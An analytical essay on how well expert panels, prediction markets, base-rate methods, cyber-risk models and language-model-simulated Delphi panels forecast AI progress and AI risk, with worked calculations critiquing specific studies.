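People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI tend to leave out the "if". An 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance of its coming by 2050 in that case make a 40% chance by 2050. For the total to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

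The question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so the panel was, strictly, forecasting its own future opinion. This rule avoids a later dispute over the definition, but a panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to accept that AGI exists should name a later date. Such questions are also easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how the post had presented an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised the post and its report.

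The same survey included a question that people could check much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task (in hours of a human expert's time) that the model can complete with a given probability. METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, then fits a curve relating that time to each model's chance of success, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already within the range of the three groups' forecasts with nearly eight months of the year left.

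The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would pass eight hours around September 2027. Yet the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which would require the doubling time to lengthen to between two and a half and three years from 2027 on. The superforecasters said 2028. It looks as if the experts answered the two questions separately and didn't check one against the other, though they may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown. A Delphi facilitator could have raised the inconsistency with them between rounds.

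*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with events. Todd, a panellist, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

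Todd scored the December forecasts in October, which biases the comparison towards finding them too low. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before December, but one that is too high can't be confirmed as such until then. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. The misses on the two benchmarks are too large for this bias to matter. Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

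Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts expected faster progress, with a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. AI solved one in September 2026, which Todd had thought only 7% likely by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now also matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as those in ForecastBench, and that almost nobody had thought this possible a year earlier.

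Most panellists have changed their broad views only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, so the 2022 results don't show that superforecasters will always expect slower progress.

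### The dates on offer

| Forecasters | Asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including a long Turing test and robotic skills | Median September 2032 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Same as Metaculus | Expected year 2036 |
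| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | See above | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | See above | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system has shifted considerably. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By February 2025 it was April 2030, with an interquartile range of October 2026 to April 2038 (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020)). A year later it had moved later, to 2033, even though AI had kept pace with or beaten most benchmark forecasts. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page gives the date as September 2032 as of 15 March 2026. All of these forecasts predate the mathematical results of the autumn.

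Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that uses the same criteria, so the gap between 2032 and 2036 isn't due to different definitions. Some of it probably comes from comparing a median with a mean. If a few people think AGI might take until 2090, their forecasts make the mean later without changing the median.

80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. A system could do most remote jobs and still fail it for lack of robotic skills, or pass it without being able to work on a long project or have a new scientific idea. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament used the same definition, so their forecasts can be compared with those on Metaculus. They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048, whereas in early 2026 Metaculus gave it a 25% chance by 2029. Some of that gap is due to ChatGPT, which came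 out just after the tournament, and some is probably because Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For automating every *occupation*, the median answer was only a 20% chance by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right, unless respondents were thinking of jobs such as priest, where people may want a human. The survey's record on nearer-term questions is also poor. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

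### Base rates for something that has never happened

A base rate requires past cases, and nobody has built AGI before. Forecasters therefore choose a broader *reference class*, such as ambitious research goals or technologies that transformed the economy, and ask how often its members succeeded. But AI may differ from the rest of the class in ways that make this success rate a poor guide.

The Millennium Prize Problems show how forecasting from a base rate can go wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. That rate suggests about a 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%, chance of another solution within five years. This is close to the 20% chance that LEAP's experts gave AI of solving one by 2030, and it would have looked sensible in 2025. AI then solved one about a year after the panel answered, when the same rate gives only a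 4% chance of a solution in any one year. A single early solution could be luck, but the base rate reflected only the work of human mathematicians, and AI was now working on the problems too.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, is the best-known attempt to do this systematically for AGI. Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each of which might have succeeded. Let *f* be the probability that someone would have given the first trial. After *n* failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

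1 / (1/f + n)

so every failure lowers it a little. The probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials works out as

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With *f* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events about which nothing is known. That value implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson therefore chose a more reasonable *f* using reference classes, such as how long ambitious scientific goals have taken and how long mathematical conjectures have stayed open.

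Researchers also have to decide what counts as a trial. It could be a calendar year since 1956, when the field got its name, which makes about 70 failed trials so far, or it could be a fixed amount of research. If research effort has grown by 10% a year and continues to, the past 70 years contain only about 11 years' worth of work at the 2026 level, and the next ten years will contain 17.5. The table shows the resulting probability of AGI within ten years.

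| First-trial probability *f* | Trial = one calendar year | Trial = one year of research at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 59% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 2% |

Even without the Laplace row, the estimates range from 1% to 14%. Davidson's central estimate, from a mixture of such choices, was about 8% by 2036. The method doesn't establish which row is right, but somebody who claims 0.01% or 90% has to explain why their figure is so far from these estimates.

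It also deliberately leaves out evidence about how capable current systems are. That was a reasonable way to get a starting point in 2021, but by now the evidence should count for much more than the starting point. Suppose that what AI did in 2026 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI comes within ten years as in one where it doesn't. A prior of 6% then becomes 39%, though a prior of 1% becomes only 9%. The factor of ten is invented, and people who disagree about AGI would mostly disagree about what it should be.

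### Which trend?

Trend extrapolation has a better record here than base rates, but it also requires forecasters to choose which trend to extend. Progress on many measures sped up after 2024. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster pace would last, and put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, so those forecasts were too low. Todd also admits misjudging what steady progress looks like. If scores at the low end of a benchmark grow by a constant factor, a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size step as a rise from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who sees 10% and expects 12% next will be far too low.

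Some abilities don't improve smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly became much better at when users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Even a steady trend in an average score can be no help in predicting when a particular dangerous skill will arrive.

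Even people who expected very fast progress have underestimated it lately. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and many readers thought it extreme. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. Its leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a probability of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November.

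Lifland and colleagues responded by extrapolating several recent trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and how much faster its staff say AI makes them. These trends suggest that an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because they cover much the same period and, in several cases, the same company. METR's estimate influenced the new forecast most, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were near 1.3, there would be much less reason to move the dates. But the forecast can at least be tested soon, because Lifland and colleagues all expect such an AI in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

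## What have these methods produced when applied to AI risk?

Expert panels and risk models have produced many estimates of how likely AI is to cause serious harm, but it is too early to judge the accuracy of the main ones. A Delphi panel of 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel defined catastrophe very broadly, though, and the format of the questions may have pushed the figures up. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks show more of the reasoning behind their results, but small errors in their many inputs can multiply into large errors in the results.

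### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report on a three-round Delphi led from MIT between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They assessed 24 risks, ranging from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds any precautions specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

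The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks that the panel rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapon design) | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
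| Competitive dynamics (unsafe releases because of a race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far such experts might be from the truth.

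Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's answers, one another's comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model. Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, although others should be able to calculate this from the public data. The ratings may have changed little, because later questionnaires came with each panellist's earlier answers filled in, so keeping them took no effort. The published examples of feedback also suggest that panellists saw the group's severity ratings only before the third round, which would have left them one chance to revise their own in response.

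The workload can't have encouraged much reflection either. A full rating of one risk required 38 numbers: ten for severity, 14 for how vulnerable different industries are, and 14 for how vulnerable and how responsible seven kinds of people and organisations are. Panellists rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, but these averaged more than eight per person. Fully rating that many risks takes over 300 numbers, compared with the 207 questions that Sackman hurried through for Bell Canada.

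### What counts as a catastrophe?

The panel's scale covered ten kinds of harm, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it was catastrophic in any one of them. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state and a financial loss above $100 billion.

The financial threshold is by far the easiest of these to reach, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Equating it with a million deaths implies a rate of $100,000 per death. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 22 specialists, reports that California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That implies a much higher rate of $20 million per death, at which a loss of $100 billion corresponds to 5,000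 deaths.

Panellists could also disagree about how to count financial losses. One thought that pragmatic mitigations would struggle to keep losses from discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, enough to count as a catastrophe if losses are added up over time, but not if a single event has to cause them. Another panellist asked whether harm meant the total or only the increase over a world without AI.

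The answer matters most for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. If the total is $300 billion a year and AI causes a tenth of it, AI's share passes $100 billion in under four years. If losses can be added up over several years in this way, the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks looks too low. If the loss has to come from one event, or if the panellists were thinking of a million deaths, 21% might well be too high.

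Saeri and colleagues knew about much of this. In a pilot test, they raised the threshold for "catastrophic" financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses end at $10 billion. They also acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

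### A hundred points and five boxes

A panelist with no real opinion may spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20 on catastrophe. The average would be 5% if a quarter of the panel did this and everyone else put no points on catastrophe, and 10% if half the panel did.

The five risks in the table had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an even spread of points would give 3, so the panel as a whole didn't just spread its points evenly. But the answers about the welfare of AI systems suggest that the format does put a floor under the probabilities. None of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, and panellists wrote that they found the scale hard to apply, so Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts. Its average probability of catastrophe with mitigations was still at least 5%, like that of all the other risks. A figure of 5% may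 therefore mean little more than that panellists hesitated to enter zero.

A few high answers can also raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 82%, the average is 10% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report the average and note that panellists differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, so the average could be far from the median.

The ranking of the risks is also weak because a different set of people rated each risk. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. People who work on a risk may well consider it more serious than their colleagues do. In a separate question, all the panellists saw the whole list and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks (chosen by 27%) and power centralization (24%)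 were near the top on both measures, so their high ranking is more reliable.

The difference between the two scenarios is weak evidence about which policies would work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies. The highest risk figures also had the most room to fall.

### From 24 risks to one

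It is tempting to combine the figures. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, six have a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the experts think a catastrophe by 2030 is 89% likely, because the risks are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the joint probability. The risks also overlap by definition. If terrorists use AI to design a biological weapon, this counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other catastrophes on the list.

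At the other extreme, the less likely catastrophes might happen only if the likeliest one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%, the same as for the likeliest. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with any chance from 21.5% to 100%.

Cross-impact analysis should fill this kind of gap. A full matrix for 24 risks would need 552 conditional probabilities, too many to request on top of the other questions. But the five risks in the table form only ten pairs. The organisers could have asked for the chance that both risks in each pair cause a catastrophe, or just for the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind.

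The missing joint probability also makes it hard to judge the panel's forecasts in 2030. Suppose that no catastrophe has happened by then. If the risks were independent, the panel's forecasts implied only an 11% chance of this, so the outcome would favour, by about nine to one, a sceptic who had put all the risks near zero. If the catastrophes could only happen together, the forecasts implied a 78.5% chance, and the outcome would favour the sceptic by less than 1.3 to one.

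Judges would also have to decide which scenario to score. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that nobody adds precautions specific to AI, but California's governor signed the state's AI law in September 2025, the month the survey began. If more such laws follow, supporters of the panel could argue that its business-as-usual forecasts can't be scored because that assumption didn't hold. Judges could score the mitigation forecasts instead, but the panel had no list of mitigations to compare with what governments did.

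Forecasts about the lower levels of harm could be scored sooner and more easily. For example, a privacy breach that affects more than a million people counts as "severe", and such breaches are common enough to provide a track record within a year or two. Scorers would still need a rule for deciding when AI caused a breach.

### Experts or forecasters?

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, some of them from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The panel's highest figure is at least 60 times as large as any of these estimates.

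Most of that gap could come from the definitions, because a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths. If the chance of a disaster falls with the square root of its death toll, roughly as it has for past wars, a disaster 800 times as deadly is about 28 times less likely. The panel's 21.5% for a million deaths then becomes 0.8% for 800 million. That is still higher than the tournament figures, but part of the 21.5% presumably reflects financial losses and other harms that kill far fewer people. AI might not follow the pattern of wars, so the calculation shows only that the two sets of figures could be consistent.

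Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's judgements as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because a figure within a factor of ten of 10% could be anything from 1% to 100%, and the Metaculus question's threshold for deaths is far lower than the panel's.

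They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that the specialists had no record of accurate forecasts, and that earlier research found such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than the wider field. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by a colleague, 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a form anyone could use to nominate themselves.

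None of this shows that the panel is too pessimistic, since superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. But the panel's figures are too weak to support some of the policy conclusions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. As examples, Saeri and colleagues cite guidelines for dams, where engineers calculate the chance that a particular structure fails and estimate how many people would die. Saeri and colleagues say their own figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel is better evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, and about what, than that any particular risk exceeds a limit written for dams.

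Its other results can't be scored at all. The panel considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Responsibility is partly a moral question, so no event in 2030 could settle it. A Delphi panel is still a reasonable way to find out what specialists think about responsibility.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

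Murray and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is, they broke cyberattacks into parts that specialists know something about. Each of their nine models describes one kind of attack and calculates

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To succeed, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining further access, and stealing or encrypting data. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

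The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from published data and case studies. They then had to estimate how AI changes it. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a panel under the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The panel dealt with one of the nine models, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. (For the other eight, language models supplied the estimates.)

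The specialists estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step using an AI that can solve a particular test problem. They didn't forecast how good AI will become. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real security flaws. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, the model needed 50 estimates from each specialist. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the specialist's confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

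A computer then drew values at random from one specialist's ranges, multiplied them together, and repeated this many times across the panel. This produced a spread of possible losses for each level of AI ability.

The main advantage of this design is that users can update the result without a new panel. When Murray and colleagues ran the models, the best AI system solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. By the end of 2025 the best score was 82%, and anyone could enter a harder problem and get a new estimate. But once AI systems solve every task, the models can't account for further progress.

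Benchmark scores are also a weak guide to real attacks. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's specialists thought benchmarks showed whether an ability exists, but not how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. Some steps in an attack have no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues found none for tricking people into revealing passwords, so in their models they inferred that ability from hacking problems.

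The panel's answers varied most on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and less on the chances of completing a step. On those quantities, the disagreement grew as the test problems got harder. This is useful to know, because it suggests that better data on how many criminals would use AI could settle more of the disagreement than another study of their techniques. (Probabilities can't go above 100%, though, which limits how far people can differ on them.)

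Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One specialist estimated a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

### How errors multiply

If AI raises each of the four main factors by 50%, the expected loss becomes about five times as large (1.5⁴). This is a good reason to model the factors separately and then multiply them, since someone who looked at each factor alone might think that AI made little difference.

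Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose that specialists overestimate each of ten factors by 20%, which would be excellent accuracy for such questions. The final figure is then about six times too high (1.2¹⁰). If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the final figure will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. Unrelated errors are unlikely, because a specialist who is too impressed by AI will tend to overrate its effect on every factor.

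Multiplying the factors also gives the most extreme specialist a lot of influence. Suppose eight people think that AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, and a ninth thinks that it makes each four times as large. The eight estimates each imply a fivefold increase in losses, and the ninth implies a 256-fold increase. The average is a 33-fold increase, which nobody on the panel believes. Something like this seems to have happened in the ransomware model, where the average increase in losses was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. When results are this lopsided, the median better summarizes what the panel thought, although a planner can't ignore the chance that the ninth specialist is right.

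Specialists can also go wrong by giving the right answer to a slightly different question. Imagine an attack with six steps. Half of all companies have weak defences, and attackers complete each step against them 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and attackers complete each step 30% of the time. Averaged over all companies, each step works 60% of the time. Multiplying 60% by itself six times gives a 4.7% chance of success, but the true figure is

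0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27

An attacker who has completed five steps is almost certainly inside a weakly defended company, so the chance of completing the sixth is about 90%, not 60%. Murray and colleagues ask specialists for the chance of each step given success in the one before, but the specialists have to make this adjustment in their heads. If they forget, the result in this example is less than a fifth of the correct value.

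Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections directly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows as quickly as in a cross-impact matrix. Some of the same researchers propose using a Bayesian network, a remedy that also suits cross-impact analysis. Their network includes the strength of the defenders, which would handle the example above. But Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

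The models' simplifications bias the results in both directions. They leave out improvements by defenders, which makes the estimated losses too high. They also treat every step of an attack as essential, which makes the estimates too low because a real attacker may find a way around a failed step. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that specialists could find exactly where they disagree, and the models serve that purpose better than the MIT panel's single figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

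### The attacks that nobody modelled

Murray and colleagues chose their nine attacks using a procedure very close to morphological analysis, though they don't call it that. They listed five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and several methods of attack, and looked at the combinations. They removed combinations that seemed unrealistic or too similar to others, and those where they expected AI to help very little. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.

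The procedure has the same weakness as Norway's defence scenarios. Murray and colleagues excluded attacks by amateurs on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out, but an AI that gave amateurs professional skills would change that. The researchers acknowledge the problem, using the example of amateurs attacking a uranium plant's control systems. Because no such attacks have happened, the model would start with zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying those figures by any improvement would still give zero.

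None of the nine models covers the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services. An attack on a city's ambulance dispatch could kill people without costing much money, and the models measure harm only in dollars.

For these reasons, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the results of many such models as lower bounds. A lower bound can still help someone decide which defence to improve first. It is much less suitable for showing that an AI system is safe enough to release, because the attacks missing from the model might be the ones that matter. Even a lower bound needs reasonably accurate estimates for the attacks the model includes, and the errors described above could make those estimates too high.

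A framework by Wisakanto and others, which Jackson and colleagues describe, is closer to morphological analysis. It lists aspects of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors examine how these could combine to cause harm and place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability. Examining combinations should reveal some dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss, and bands avoid implying more precision than poor data can support. But two risks in the same band may differ a good deal, and a band is harder to prove wrong than a number.

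### What would test a risk model?

The data for checking the ransomware model are poor, even though it should be the easiest model to check because criminals attack small companies all the time. Companies often keep attacks quiet, criminals reveal little about their failures, and sources give widely different figures for the same thing. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also lose the AI-free baseline they need for comparison.

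For the worst risks, nobody can check the whole model against events. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid until it has been tested against real outcomes, but these models are meant to help prevent the outcomes that would test them.

They suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models agree that one precaution would reduce losses more than another, a planner may be able to act on that even when their dollar estimates differ widely. But the agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share the same benchmarks, published data and few specialists, as they often will in a small field. Murray, for example, co-authored the cyber models, the workshop paper and the MIT study.

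Their most practical suggestion is to test parts of a model. Researchers could ask novice hackers to complete one step of an attack on a test network, give half of them an AI system, and compare the results with the panel's estimates. If the true success rate with AI is about 60%, a trial with 50 people in the AI group would typically measure it to within seven percentage points. Separate trials of six steps would put the chance of completing all six within roughly 30% of its true value on the test network, as long as the trials for later steps start from where a successful attacker would be. This is probably far more precise than the panel's estimates. The trials wouldn't measure how many criminals would try the attack, and novices on a test network may do better or worse than criminals facing a real company. But the specialists would get feedback on some of their estimates within months.

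## Can panels of language models replace human experts?

Language models can now forecast questions that resolve within a few months about as well as the best human forecasters. That doesn't show that they can replace experts on AI risk, where most estimates can't be checked and there is often no market price. Several "experts" played by one model also mostly make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers helps very little.

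*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* already uses language models in place of human experts for the estimates in eight of the nine attacks it models. Human experts supplied the estimates for the ninth, ransomware.

### One model in every seat

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe a procedure in which language models act as both the panellists and the mediator. The organisers write a question, assemble evidence and describe five people for a model to play. For cybersecurity, these personas were a defender with ten years' experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with written reasons. The mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which persona gave them.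 The personas revise their answers, and the organisers take the mean or, for skewed quantities, the median.

A three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz put the 50 questions from the human ransomware panel to a panel simulated by GPT-5.1. The run took 11 minutes and cost $11. At that price, organisers can repeat the exercise whenever evidence changes or somebody disputes an assumption.

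### Filling in a missing score

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They used three benchmarks of hacking ability, each with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI systems. They removed one success rate at a time, showed the panel the remaining rates and descriptions of the systems, and asked for the missing figure.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, average error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation, average error | Average error from predicting the mean of the other systems |
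|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 points | 0.95, 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 points | 0.98, 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 points | 0.93, 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

Memorized scores don't explain these results. When the models gave Cybench scores without seeing the other systems' results, they were off by an average of 13 to 19 points. The other two benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended.

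The correlation for BountyBench slightly overstates forecasting skill, though. AI systems repair between 25% and 90% of its security flaws but detect at most 12.5%, so a forecaster who knows only the kind of task will do well. Within a single kind of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

The personas' stated ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. Risk models like the ransomware one draw random values from such ranges, so if the ranges are too narrow, the modelled range of possible losses will be too narrow as well.

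Estimating a missing score is also much easier than forecasting a new kind of event. One persona put GPT-4o at about 30% on Cybench because it was probably weaker than a model that had scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. Anyone who knows roughly how AI systems rank can do this, so a fairer baseline would have been a rule that interpolates between similar systems. There are no similar cases to interpolate between when forecasting the first large AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Even in these tests, the largest deviation on CyberGym came when the missing system had beaten every system the panel was shown, and forecasts of AI progress usually concern systems of that kind.

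The benchmark tests also had only one round. The five personas never saw any feedback, so they were a statistical group rather than a Delphi panel. The good results therefore can't show that the mediator or the revisions improve accuracy.

### Three human panels, rerun

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated, with language models, three studies that had relied on human experts. In the simplest study, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI's help, given a 25% chance without it. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. At least one human panel must therefore have been wrong by an average of 8 points or more, and GPT-5.1's agreement with one panel doesn't show which.

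In the ransomware study, the model panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but some of their other estimates were not. The table shows the medians for the most capable AI in the study.

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Expected losses are proportional to the product of these two numbers. With everything else equal, Opus 4.1's figures imply about 13 times the human panel's losses and 19 times GPT-5.1's. The written reasons don't explain the gap between the two model panels, because both listed much the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement.

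Another disagreement came from the wording of the question. The experts' worksheet gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay and a 30% payment rate, so "average ransom" could mean either $550,000 or, across all victims, $165,000. The human experts started from the higher figure, while four of the five personas in each model panel started from the lower one. The remaining Opus 4.1 persona first answered $575,000, then cut this to $275,000 after seeing the summary, because it was "an outlier on the high side". Delphi is supposed to work because people with good reasons for their answers keep them, but here the feedback led a persona to abandon a well-founded answer. With clearer wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

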